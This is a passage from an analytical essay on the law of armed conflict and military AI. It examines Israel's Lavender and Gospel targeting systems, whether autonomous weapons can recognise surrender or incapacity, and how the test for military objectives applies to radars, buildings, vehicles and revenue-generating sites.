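An error rate for classifying people also does not account for the others a strike kills. According to Abraham's sources, the army systematically attacked marked people at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there. An attack on a correctly identified fighter is still unlawful if the attacker expects excessive harm to the family and neighbours, so even a perfect classifier could select the target of an unlawful attack. In principle, a classifier that identifies Hamas members could also miss people who may lawfully be attacked, since someone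 with no role in Hamas may still be directly participating in hostilities on a particular day.

### Whether the harm is built into the system

Woodcock and Rehak argue that civilian harm is "pre-programmed" into Lavender and that using such software leads to systematic violations of the law. Their argument starts from the score, which Woodcock describes as the probability of membership in an armed group or "closeness" to one, and Rehak as a statistical likeness to the known cases. Because everyone in Gaza has a score, an officer can produce targets just by setting a threshold. The targets then pass into the systems that coordinate and time attacks, and eventually into the schedules of aircraft, artillery and ground troops.

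Any threshold low enough to find many fighters will also wrongly mark some civilians, but predictable error alone does not make an attack unlawful. Informants and human analysts also make mistakes at rates an army could estimate, and the law does not forbid their use. The law requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify each target and to treat the person as a civilian if doubt remains. An army could meet that standard while using Lavender only to decide whom its analysts should investigate.

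The objection to scoring people by their closeness to an armed group is harder to answer. A fighter's brother may be close to the group in every way that phone records can measure, so his high score would accurately measure something that does not make him a lawful target. Better software would not fix this unless the army also changed what it was trying to predict, and someone would have to find out what the brother himself had done.

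The strongest evidence of a violation concerns how the army used the scores. If commanders knew about one mark in ten was wrong and still told officers they need not look for the wrong ones, they failed to take an available precaution. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* similarly describes Gaza as a broader failure to follow the law, not simply a breach of the duty to review new weapons. On this reading, the harm came from an order to skip verification, which an army could also give about a list compiled by hand.

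One reply draws on Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), which argues that evaluators should examine a classifier together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and speed of operation. If "the system" includes the 20-second check and the demand for thousands of targets, Woodcock and Rehak's claim fits the officers' account well. The claim does not extend to every program that scores people.

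Woodcock has also suggested how such practices could spread. In *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), a University of Amsterdam interview about her doctoral thesis, she points out that commanders must use discretion to apply vague standards such as "feasible precautions", and that AI can influence how they do so. For example, if 20 seconds became the normal length of a check, a commander might come to regard an hour as infeasible, even though the army itself chose the number of targets.

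### Human approval in practice

Checking that a target is male can catch only some kinds of error. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. If officers reject the women, 80 errors remain among 980 people, and the error rate falls from 10% to 8.2%. A male rescue worker, or a man who has bought a fighter's old phone, would still pass the check.

Officers may also not have known when to be sceptical. A former senior military official quoted in the Washington Post investigation said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. Human Rights Watch says that people tend to trust automated outputs too much, sometimes even when they have contradictory information. Officers who had heard that the system was 90% accurate would have had another reason to defer to it.

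Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article for Israel National News, argues that the system was necessary because Hamas was holding more than 240 hostages, Israel's allies wanted a quick end to the war, and analysts could not cross-reference records fast enough to find tens of thousands of targets within weeks. Neustein argues that without automation Israel would have had to abandon individual targeting and flatten whole areas, and that human judgement is also biased.

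Time pressure is a better argument for using Lavender to search for people than for approving each result in 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 people in about 206 hours. If each check took half an hour, 100 officers working eight-hour days would need about 23 days. At two hours each, they would need about three months. The army could also have limited the longer checks to people it was about to bomb. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects a military's self-imposed time pressure as an excuse. Neustein would answer that other governments imposed the pressure on Israel, but those governments did not decide how many junior members the army tried to kill.

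New testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *Naza*, whose title is the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), explain in *'NAZA'* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers anonymously over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in news investigations, so the film is not fully independent of the earlier reporting and may repeat some of the same witnesses. In *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, officers describe an AI-assisted system that identified targets using data from thousands of hacked mobile phones. They say the army considered the words "daddy's home", heard through a child's phone, reason enough to bomb.

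That phrase is evidence of where a man is but not of whether he is a fighter, so it doesn't make the original mark more accurate. It also reveals that a child is in the house. One officer recalled hundreds of cases of knowing in real time that a family was going about its normal life, with a baby crying or a television on, and then clearing the strike. When the directors asked why, the officer answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." More information would not have changed these decisions, because the officer already knew that civilians were there.

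Abraham and Szor conclude from the testimony that the mass killing of civilians was premeditated and that "the killing itself was the point". The officer's account is direct evidence that some people who approved strikes knew whom they would kill. It is weaker evidence of what the most senior commanders intended, which has to be inferred from many statements and orders. Israel maintains that it tries hard to spare civilians and accuses Hamas of using them as human shields, an accusation Hamas rejects. The army did not immediately respond to Reuters about the film.

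Ben Daniel's essay, which is mostly argument, contends that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions, and that Israel could not have killed on this scale without it. The first claim fits the officers' account of quick individual approvals. The second is more doubtful, and his own evidence partly undercuts it. In the newspaper account he cites, Netanyahu responded to the shortage of approved targets by saying that he did not care about targets and that the army should bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed as heavily without Lavender. Neustein relies on a similar guess about a war without AI but draws the opposite moral. Experts in law and military AI told +972 Magazine that concerted human decisions were responsible, not machines that had escaped control.

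### From approved strikes to autonomous ones

Campaigners against autonomous weapons do not consider Lavender to be one. Mines Action Canada compares Lavender to an intelligence officer rather than to a weapon's guidance system. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, agrees that a human separately decides whether to strike, but argues that Lavender shows the same loss of meaningful human control as autonomous weapons.

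A weapon built to attack people on a list like Lavender's would reproduce the errors in that list, including those caused by the definition and threshold used to compile it, and would add its own. If 90% of the names were right and the weapon matched a face to the right name 95% of the time, about 86% of its strikes would hit someone who was correctly listed. Under the narrow definition in the example above, the figure would be about 48%.

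Other evidence from Gaza does not apply well to autonomous weapons. Lavender used records that Israel had gathered over years of surveillance, while a drone may have only a few seconds of video of a stranger. Lavender's 10% error rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would misjudge people from their appearance or behaviour.

The officers' testimony is also not enough to determine how much difference their approval made. That depends on how many marks they rejected and how many of those rejections were right, and the army has published neither figure. If the 20-second check stopped almost nothing, the process was already close to an autonomous one in its ability to tell fighters from civilians. That would not show that human approval is useless, because the officers had neither the time nor the instructions to do it properly. The army could test this on old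 cases by giving one group of officers 20 seconds with each mark and another group several hours with the raw intelligence, then comparing both groups' decisions with what independent investigators later established about each person.

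## Recognising surrender, wounds and unconsciousness

In Gaza, Israeli officers had to work out who was a fighter. This is usually clear when two uniformed armies fight each other, and a classifier that recognised the enemy's uniform would get most cases right. But the law also protects soldiers while they are hors de combat (out of the fight), so a weapon that has correctly recognised an enemy soldier must still establish whether that protection applies.

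### What the law requires

Under article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a soldier is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly surrenders or is incapacitated. The article protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. An attacker who carelessly overlooks a surrender and fires therefore breaks the rule. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, by the philosophers Umbrello and Wood, notes that such an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the person was hors de combat. A wound alone does not protect a soldier, so one who has lost a leg but is still shooting remains a lawful target.

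State practice suggests three conditions for an effective surrender. The soldier must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting, and retreating does not count. A reasonable opponent in the same circumstances must be able to notice this act. The soldier must then obey the captor's reasonable orders, such as to kneel or stand still.

In 1991 US tanks fitted with plough blades filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. A US report argued that an offer of surrender must come when the attackers can receive it and act on it. In a later incident in Iraq, made public in 2010 through leaked military logs, an Apache helicopter crew reported that two insurgents had got out of their truck wanting to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Critics have called the advice wrong, because the law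 requires only a clear signal. The crew had recognised the attempt to surrender, so a machine that was better at recognising gestures would not have changed the outcome under the same instructions.

### No agreed signal

No treaty gives a full list of the gestures that count as surrender. The Hague Regulations of 1907 mention laying down arms, and many military manuals add raising the hands. Under the official commentary on the 1977 protocol, a soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising their hands, even while still carrying weapons. The ICRC's definition lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, but also includes surrender in "any other suitable fashion", so no set of training examples can cover every valid gesture.

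States disagree even about what a white flag means. Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic teach their soldiers that it means surrender. The United States treats it as a sign of a wish to negotiate, and Canada and Côte d'Ivoire say that it does not necessarily mean surrender. The British manual includes both interpretations. In law, a party shows the flag only to ask whether the enemy will receive a communication, but in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during a fight. Annotators trained in Belgium and the United States could therefore label the same video clip differently.

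At Goose Green, in the Falklands war of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. Apparently only one group of Argentines was surrendering. Even software that detected the flag perfectly could not have determined from it how many soldiers were surrendering.

Signals of surrender also vary with the type of unit. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, describes tank crews who surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and climbing out on top, and submarines that surface and fly a white flag. He thinks machines might learn to recognise these signals because they are large and distinctive. Infantry are much harder to classify, because a protected soldier and a lawful target can look the same.

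| What a camera records | Lawful target | Protected person |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier lying still | Asleep, or waiting in ambush | Unconscious from a blast |
| A soldier bending with a rifle | About to shoulder it and fire | Laying it down to surrender |
| A soldier moving towards enemy lines | Attacking | Wounded, giving up and seeking medical care |
| Someone descending by parachute | A paratrooper | A pilot escaping from a stricken aircraft |

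The rifle example comes from the ICRC, which also points out that wounded people may gesture incoherently because of pain. A few more seconds of video would settle some of these cases, since the bending soldier will either leave the rifle on the ground or raise it. The soldier lying still is harder to classify, because an observer might need to have seen the blast to tell unconsciousness from sleep, and a drone that arrives afterwards has no record of it. The ICRC adds that a person's status can change within seconds. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon ten minutes before it strikes cannot know whether a soldier will surrender in the meantime.

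### Sparrow's argument about intentions

Sparrow writes about the ethics of these weapons and leaves their legality to lawyers. He assumes a machine that can tell soldiers from civilians and argues that it may still fail to recognise surrender, because it has to perceive what people are doing as well as what they are, which is harder. This part of the argument is weaker now because computer vision has improved greatly since 2015.

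Sparrow's other reason has held up better. He thinks that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, because signals vary and the two sides may follow different conventions. The soldier intends to stop fighting, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it unreasonable for the enemy not to see it. The soldier may also be feigning surrender in order to attack, which is perfidy, the crime of exploiting an enemy's respect for the law. Troops may fire on people who appear to be surrendering if they have good reason to think it is a trick.

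Sparrow sets out three standards of reliability that a machine might have to meet, without choosing between them: what soldiers actually achieve in battle, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. Soldiers' actual performance is not a very high standard. In December 2023 Israeli troops in Gaza killed three Israeli hostages who were showing a white flag, and *When White Flags Turn Red in Gaza* reports that Israel's military chief of staff called the shootings contrary to the rules of engagement. No reliable figure exists for how often soldiers make such mistakes, so engineers have no numerical target even for the lowest standard.

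Sparrow's conclusion depends on how long the weapon operates alone. A torpedo on a "tight leash" may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the target ship surrenders before impact, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime, because a person checked the ship before firing. An underwater drone that hunts warships across a wide area is on a "long leash" and picks targets that nobody has checked. Its commander might calculate that it will rarely hit a ship that has surrendered, but Sparrow doubts that this is enough if attackers owe a duty of care to each individual and not just to people in general. With infantry, the commander could infer little from a check at launch about the moment of impact unless the leash were very short.

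### Soldiers who cannot fight back

Umbrello and Wood consider soldiers who are unhurt and have not surrendered. In their main example, set in the 1991 Gulf War, a column of Coalition tanks meets an isolated Iraqi platoon in the desert. The Iraqis have only small arms and no radio, so they can neither damage the tanks nor call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that the platoon is in the column's power and therefore hors de combat, unless it commits a hostile act or tries to escape. If Coalition foot soldiers were walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis could harm them and would be lawful targets, even though the Iraqis' own position would be no better.

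By the same reasoning, a company of riflemen would be protected from an autonomous Reaper drone that flew over them on its way to another target, but not from the same drone if it were escorting a team of Navy SEALs. Hors de combat status would then depend on the attacker and on who else was nearby, so a picture of the riflemen would not be enough to determine it. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard would suit all autonomous weapons, or even one type of weapon in every battle. Commanders would need to be able to change the standard as conditions changed, for instance after their forces took control of a city.

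Few armies would accept that reading of "in the power". Wood later described it as "arguably incorrect" in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, because a healthy soldier whom nobody has detained can always choose to keep fighting. The United States similarly allows attacks on retreating troops because they may regroup. The Iraqi platoon could ambush a supply convoy the next day. Umbrello and Wood accept that people may reasonably disagree about the tank case, but if their reading is right, better-protected machines would have fewer lawful human targets.

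### Denial of quarter

Article 40 of the protocol prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may violate the rule, depending on the circumstances. It is mainly concerned about the use of such weapons in swarms or otherwise at scale, because the attacker could then expect them to repeatedly strike people who were already out of the fight.

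The number of drones matters partly because a soldier who surrenders to a machine stays on the battlefield until someone collects him. If each passing drone has a probability *r* of recognising his surrender, and the drones' errors are independent, his chance of surviving *n* of them is *r*ⁿ. With *r* at 95%, he has a 60% chance of surviving 10 drones and a 36% chance of surviving 20. If all the drones run the same software and see the same scene, their errors will not be independent, and he may survive all 20 or die at the first. Either way, a 95% success rate in a test of single encounters could badly mislead a commander about how many people would survive.

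Whether using a weapon that recognises surrender poorly amounts to denial of quarter may depend on the commander's intention. Sparrow points out that a commander might sincerely wish the weapon were better at this. That commander would comply with a rule against deliberately denying people the chance to surrender, but not with a rule requiring armies to safeguard that chance. The law's wording fits the first rule more easily, but an army that knows its weapons will leave no survivors can hardly defend their use by saying it wished otherwise.

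*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons but holds that one guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. On this view, an autonomous weapon arguably needs some minimal ability to recognise people hors de combat, unless its users avoid the problem, for example by using it for single strikes. A drone that explodes on impact cannot attack the people it has wounded a second time, but if an army sends 40 of them to the same trench, the later ones may strike people whom the earlier ones have disabled.

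### Reading signals from posture

The main legal reply to Sparrow is that soldiers who want to surrender have to make it clear, because Article 41 protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender. On this view, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* sets out, a machine needs to recognise only outward patterns, such as laying down a weapon and raising the hands, and does not have to infer intentions. The paper cites claims that certain South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it.

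This answers much of the argument about intentions, since a soldier who secretly wants to surrender is not protected from human attackers either. It is a weaker answer to the problem of ambiguous gestures. The article gives no error rates for the sentry guns. Recognising surrender is also easier for a fixed gun that can broadcast an order and wait than for a drone diving at someone who cannot hear it.

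The Rendulic rule judges attackers by what they could reasonably know. On its own, it would let an army reduce its duty to recognise the wounded by buying less capable sensors. The duty to take feasible precautions limits this, because a commander who has better sensors available may have to use them.

Engineers would probably begin with pose estimation, in which software locates a person's joints in an image and classifies the posture. A simple rule might classify a person as surrendering if both wrists are above the head, and no weapon is within reach, for three seconds. It would recognise a textbook surrender but miss a surrendering man who could not raise a broken arm. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes problems of this kind, including recognising basic signs of surrender, as ranging from easy to difficult but not impossible. In its worked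 example, an algorithm finds Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a military hospital. This is at the easy end because the markings, unlike a frightened soldier's gestures, are designed to be visible and uniform.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests that software should recognise people who are actively fighting, rather than those who have surrendered or are incapacitated, and exclude everyone else as targets. The weapon would then hold fire if it did not recognise a gesture. The paper proposes training the software on the many videos available online, but the data had not yet been collected. These videos may also be a poor sample, because armies choose what to publish and have little reason to show surrenders that their own side ignored.

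*ATRACT* (2026) concerns a robotic system to support casualty triage, the sorting of wounded people by urgency, and draws on research into recognising actions and poses from drone video. Good results in triage would not show that a weapon could safely use the same software. A triage robot that mistakes a resting soldier for a casualty wastes a medic's time, but a weapon that makes the opposite mistake may kill someone the law protects.

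No published test appears to give error rates for recognising surrender or incapacity under the conditions a weapon would encounter. Testers would need about 300 independent cases without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that software misses fewer than 1% of surrenders. Actors could stage 300 surrenders in a few days, but the footage would lack much of the smoke, panic and injury of a real battle.

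### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to drones, and people interpreted their signals. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench gestured to a Ukrainian drone above him. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. Ukraine had already published instructions for surrendering to a drone, which told Russian soldiers to put down their weapons, raise their hands and follow it. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its remotely controlled ground robots in the Kharkiv region, and that drones had then guided them to Ukrainian positions.

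These cases are good evidence that a surrender procedure can work without a soldier present to accept it, but not that software can recognise a surrender. At Bakhmut the crew responded to an ambiguous gesture by giving the man an instruction and seeing whether he followed it. An autonomous weapon could in principle do the same with a loudspeaker or a printed note, and compliance would be better evidence of surrender than a pose. But it would need time to wait for a response and troops nearby to take the prisoner. A drone with a few minutes of battery left and a warhead as its only payload could not deliver the message or wait for a response.

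Sparrow considers a more technical procedure, an electronic beacon that transmits an agreed surrender signal. He finds it plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles but not for every infantry soldier, and still less for insurgents. States would also have to decide whether to protect a soldier who raises his hands but has no working beacon. If they do, the weapon must be able to recognise gestures after all; otherwise, he could be killed because of a flat battery. A beacon would also make false surrender easier, because sending the signal takes only the press of a button.

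### Holding fire when unsure

A soldier who hesitates over an ambiguous gesture may die, but if a drone holds fire, its army may lose only the drone. An army could set an autonomous weapon to hold fire whenever surrender seemed at all likely, at least where no friendly troops depended on it for protection. This is the best reason to think that machines might one day treat surrendering soldiers better than people do.

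Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, 50 of whom are surrendering. At an ordinary setting, it recognises 40 of the 50 and attacks the other 10. A more cautious setting prevents nine of those 10 wrongful attacks, but the weapon also does not attack 190 of the 950 soldiers who are still fighting, a fifth of the lawful targets, because something about them resembles surrender.

Those figures hold only while the enemy behaves as before. Once soldiers learn that raised hands stop the weapon, all 950 have a reason to raise them and then pick up their rifles once the weapon has gone. If they then attacked, that would be perfidy, and Sparrow suggests that recorded footage could help people identify and prosecute it. A false surrender does less harm here than it did at Goose Green, because nobody has walked forward to take prisoners. The greater danger is to soldiers who sincerely surrender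 later, since commanders who now see raised hands as a trick may set their weapons to ignore the gesture.

A stricter rule would let the weapon attack only people who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. Soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting when it approached, which Sparrow notes would be legitimate. The weapon could stop fire from a position by circling overhead, but it could not attack troops who were advancing or lying in wait. The rule would protect most people who surrender, but many armies would reject it because of this limit.

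It is also unclear how long a surrender to a machine lasts. In Sparrow's view, a soldier who lays down his rifle in front of a drone and is not taken prisoner may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, though the law does not specify how long that is. If he raises his hands to a second drone that evening, his earlier return to the fighting does not show that he is pretending now. Software that treated every such return as perfidy would therefore misclassify him.

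## Buildings, vehicles and radars as military objectives

A radar or a tank should be easier for a machine to classify than a person, because the machine does not have to judge intentions or whether the target has lost consciousness. But most of the objects that armies attack, such as bridges and warehouses, are not military in themselves. Whether an army may destroy one depends on what it does for the enemy's forces and what the attacker would gain by destroying it at that moment.

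### The two-part test

Under article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object *o* is a military objective at time *t* only if

*C*(*o*, *t*) and *A*(*o*, *t*),

where *C* is the effective contribution to military action, through nature, location, purpose or use, and *A* is the definite military advantage. States outside the protocol accept the same definition as customary law.

Most, but not all, objects that pass the first part also pass the second. The International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017) gives the example of an internet cable that carries military traffic. The cable contributes to military action, but cutting it may gain the attacker nothing because the network instantly reroutes the data. Examining the cable would not reveal this, because *A* depends on the rest of the network.

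The word "definite" is not very precise. The treaty's negotiators rejected seven other adjectives, and the rapporteur of their working group did not explain very clearly why they chose this one. Lawyers now generally take it to mean concrete and perceptible rather than speculative. The advantage must also be military. In 2005 the commission that settled claims from the Eritrea-Ethiopia war reasoned that few military advantages were more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". The study group rejected this reasoning because it would let purely political gains count.

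| How the object contributes | Example | What a sensor could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Nature: its inherent character is military | A fighter jet, even when parked | Nearly everything that matters |
| Location: it occupies a militarily important place | A bridge whose loss would cut off the enemy's supplies | That the bridge is standing, but not that the enemy lacks another route |
| Use: its present function is military | A tank holding fuel for the enemy's forces | That the tank exists, and perhaps that army lorries fill up there |
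| Purpose: the enemy intends to use it militarily | A merchant ship the enemy has decided to requisition for troops | Almost nothing until the troops board |

Purpose is the hardest of these for a machine. During the Falklands war of 1982, the British government had the power to requisition British merchant ships. A ship that was carrying troops was a military objective by use. But the International Law Association's group thought that a general power to requisition would not make any ship an objective by purpose until an attacker could determine which ships the government was going to take. The evidence need not exclude all reasonable doubt, but it must concern a specific object rather than a class of objects. A target profile describes a class, so a profile for cargo ships of a certain shape would match the requisitioned ships and all the others like them.

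### Why a radar is the easiest case

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, attacks radars. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), published by its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and destroys radars. According to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017), early weapons of this type were also intended to attack mobile missile launchers.

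An air-defence radar finds aircraft by sending radio pulses and timing the echoes, so it reveals its position whenever it transmits. The seeker on the Harpy drone picks up those pulses and, according to the vendor Palladyne AI, identifies their frequencies. Seekers of this kind typically compare a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse rhythm with those of known radars on a stored list. If the signal matches, the drone flies towards its source.

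An air-defence radar's signal is close to an ideal target profile. Engineers designed the signal for a military task, and it shows that the radar is switched on. The radar's military character also doesn't change from day to day. A working air-defence radar helps the enemy shoot at aircraft, and destroying it makes the attacker's flights safer, so a correct match is good evidence for both parts of the legal test, and much better evidence than a photograph of a warehouse.

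Some errors remain possible even here:

- **Civilian transmitters:** airports, weather services and merchant ships also use radar, and a warship may carry the same navigation radar as a trawler. The weapon's ability to tell them apart depends on how specific its stored list is.
- **Shared equipment:** Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed air-defence systems. The signal may identify the model of radar without identifying the army that owns it.
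- **Deception:** the ICRC includes spoofing among the dangers of autonomous weapons. An enemy could copy a radar's pulses with a cheap transmitter to draw the drone to an empty field, or to a place where civilians live.
- **Surroundings:** a radar on the roof of a block of flats is still a military objective, but its signal contains no information about the people below. Someone has to judge separately whether the expected harm to them would be excessive.

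IAI advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no figures for attacks or errors. The argument for the Harpy therefore rests much more on how radars work and how the law treats them than on a measured record.

IAI's smaller Mini Harpy adds a camera and an infrared sensor to the radar seeker so that it can also attack "non-emitting" targets. IAI offers it either fully autonomous or with a human operator in the loop. A missile launcher that has switched off its radar is still military by nature, and a good classifier might recognise its shape. But the weapon no longer receives the radar signal that showed what the target was doing, and its camera can just as easily be set to look for trucks, which may be civilian.

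### A truck for an hour, a hotel for a night

Like the troop-carrying bus in the ICRC's example, a civilian truck that takes soldiers to the front is a military objective only during that use, and so is a hotel that houses them for a night. Suppose the military use lasts for a time *T*, a commander confirms it at a random moment during that time, and the weapon strikes after a delay *d*. The chance that the use is still going on is then

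1 − *d*/*T*, when *d* is less than *T*.

If a truck carries soldiers for an hour and is observed at a random moment in that hour, the chance that it is still carrying them is 92% five minutes later and 50% half an hour later. For a hotel that houses soldiers for ten hours, the chance that it is still housing them half an hour after it is observed is 95%. For a radar that stays in service for years, the chance that it is still in service after half an hour is practically 100%.

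This calculation makes the autonomous weapon look better than it is, because it assumes that someone has already picked out the right truck. A weapon that selects its own targets has only a description of the type of truck. If there are 200 trucks of one model in the area and 10 are carrying soldiers, a classifier that recognises the model perfectly will wrongly treat the other 190 as targets. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, when civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

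The person who activates the weapon has to rely on several conditions holding until it strikes. Whatever matches the profile must still be contributing to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must still bring an advantage, which it may not if the front has moved. No civilian object that fits the profile must have entered the area. The expected harm to civilians must not have become excessive, for instance because a bus has parked beside the target. A commander can check most of these conditions beforehand for a radar in a desert, but they may all change overnight for the hotel.

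When the soldiers leave, the hotel becomes a civilian object again unless there is a reasonable basis for concluding that the enemy will use it again. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* points out that this limit matters most in long wars, where intelligence quickly becomes outdated. A stored picture of the hotel would still match the building long after the soldiers had left. The protocol also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use.

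These difficulties are why the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. How much this limit would exclude depends on the meaning of "nature". Most of the experts who drafted a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare thought that factories, railways, bridges and oil depots could become military objectives by nature in certain circumstances. The ICRC replied that an inherent characteristic cannot be temporary, and the International Law Association's group unanimously agreed. Under the broader reading, a weapon programmed to attack railway bridges might satisfy the limit, even though most railway bridges carry commuters.

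### Parts of buildings, and the Gospel

Object-detection software usually draws a box around each thing it recognises. Applying the law also requires knowing where one object ends and the next begins, and that boundary is not always visible. If an army uses one building in a school compound, only that building can become a military objective. The International Law Association's group was less sure whether two adjoining houses are one building or two, or whether a minaret is separate from its mosque, and recommended drawing the boundary as narrowly as reasonably possible.

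The majority of the group held that if soldiers use one flat in a tower, the whole tower becomes a military objective. A minority thought the other flats remain civilian if an attacker can identify and hit only the one in use. The majority objected that this would put armies with precise weapons under stricter rules than their enemies. It still counted damage to the other flats as civilian harm when judging whether an attack would be disproportionate.

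Israel takes a broader position. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* describes how Israel responded to criticism of its 2021 strike on the Jalaa building in Gaza, which housed media offices. Israel argued that Hamas's use of part of the building made the whole structure a military objective, so damage to the civilian offices did not enter the proportionality analysis. Some other militaries agree, but the ICRC does not. Under either view, civilians inside the building remain protected, and expected harm to them counts in the proportionality analysis.

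This dispute bears on the Gospel, an Israeli system that generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, according to Human Rights Watch. The Israeli army has said the Gospel produces recommendations for its intelligence staff, which would make it a decision-support system like Lavender. The army has not published what evidence the Gospel uses to list a building, how often staff reject a recommendation, or how many of the targets the army attacked came from the system.

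Without those facts, nobody outside the army can say how accurate the Gospel is, or even what a correct answer would be. A house might be on a list because rockets are stored there or because a suspected fighter sleeps there. Storing rockets is a clear military use. If a suspected fighter sleeps there, the army may be targeting the man rather than the house, and whether his sleeping there makes the house a military objective is a legal question that the software cannot settle. Measuring the error rate would also require evidence of how each building was used before the strike destroyed it.

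### When money counts as a contribution

Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, in July 2026 and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for drone production and navigation equipment. As Just Security explains, a warehouse that regularly passed such parts to the military would be a military objective by use. If it only stocked ordinary electronics that the army might buy one day, it would be a civilian object. The shelves could look the same in both cases, so shipping records would be more useful than camera images for telling them apart.

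Lawyers agree on the rule in that example and need only the facts, but they disagree about the rule itself when an object's contribution is money. The US Defense Department counts objects that contribute to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", which can include oil for export if the revenue pays for the war. Most states reject this. The International Law Association's group found the link between exports and military action too remote, since almost any civilian activity could be said to sustain a war in this way. It also thought American practice was inconsistent. The United States had condemned attacks on neutral oil tankers during the Iran–Iraq war in the 1980s, even though either side could have argued that it was cutting off the other's war funds.

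The best recent defence of the American position comes from Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). He accepts that earning revenue does not by itself make an object a target. The attacker must show a traceable link to military operations, and a former Defense Department general counsel has said that each extra link generally makes the advantage less certain. If an attacker were 90% sure of each of five independent links, the chance that all five held would be 59%. But Biggerstaff argues that an attacker can sometimes "follow the money", especially when a state depends heavily on one source. He cites the head of Ukraine's security service, who put oil extraction and refining at about 90% of Russia's defence budget.

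Tracing the money helps more with the first part of the test than with the second. A government that loses an oil terminal can borrow or cut pensions instead of cutting the army's budget. Proof that last year's oil money bought shells is therefore weak evidence that destroying the terminal would mean fewer shells next year. Just Security similarly objects that the effect depends on markets, national budgets and procurement decisions. Heavy dependence on oil strengthens the American argument but doesn't remove this problem.

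Both sides accept that a refinery making fuel for tanks is a military objective, even if it also earns revenue. Biggerstaff adds that as Ukraine destroys the refineries that supply Russia's forces, there is a stronger case for treating the remaining commercial refineries as military objectives by purpose. A refinery's label could therefore change because of a fire at another refinery hundreds of kilometres away, even if its own appearance and output stay the same.

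The dispute over revenue had direct consequences in Afghanistan, where international forces began operations against drug laboratories in 2008, according to the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Strikes on Drug-Processing Facilities*. In November 2017 US forces launched an air campaign against the laboratories, arguing that drug money funded the Taliban. *Denying Revenue or Wasting Money?* reports that over the following year the campaign struck as many as 200 sites, which were mud compounds with basic equipment.

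After strikes in Farah province on 5 May 2019, the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) and the UN Human Rights Office concluded that drug facilities and their workers were not lawful targets. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of their report, criminal groups owned and ran the labs, and some of the sites hit were homes and markets where nobody had processed drugs. The UN verified 39 casualties and had credible information about 37 more. US forces disputed the findings. In a statement reported by RFE/RL, they said they had collected imagery during the strikes and made "exhaustive assessments" afterwards.

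The table applies the two legal positions to one mud compound. It assumes that destroying the compound would bring a definite military advantage in every case where the compound's contribution counts.

| What happens in the compound | Most states' view | US view |
|---|---|---|
| A family lives there | Civilian object | Civilian object |
| Criminals make heroin and keep the profits | Civilian object | Civilian object |
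| Criminals make heroin and pay the Taliban a share | Civilian object | Military objective, if the money can be traced to military operations |
| Fighters store rifles there | Military objective | Military objective |

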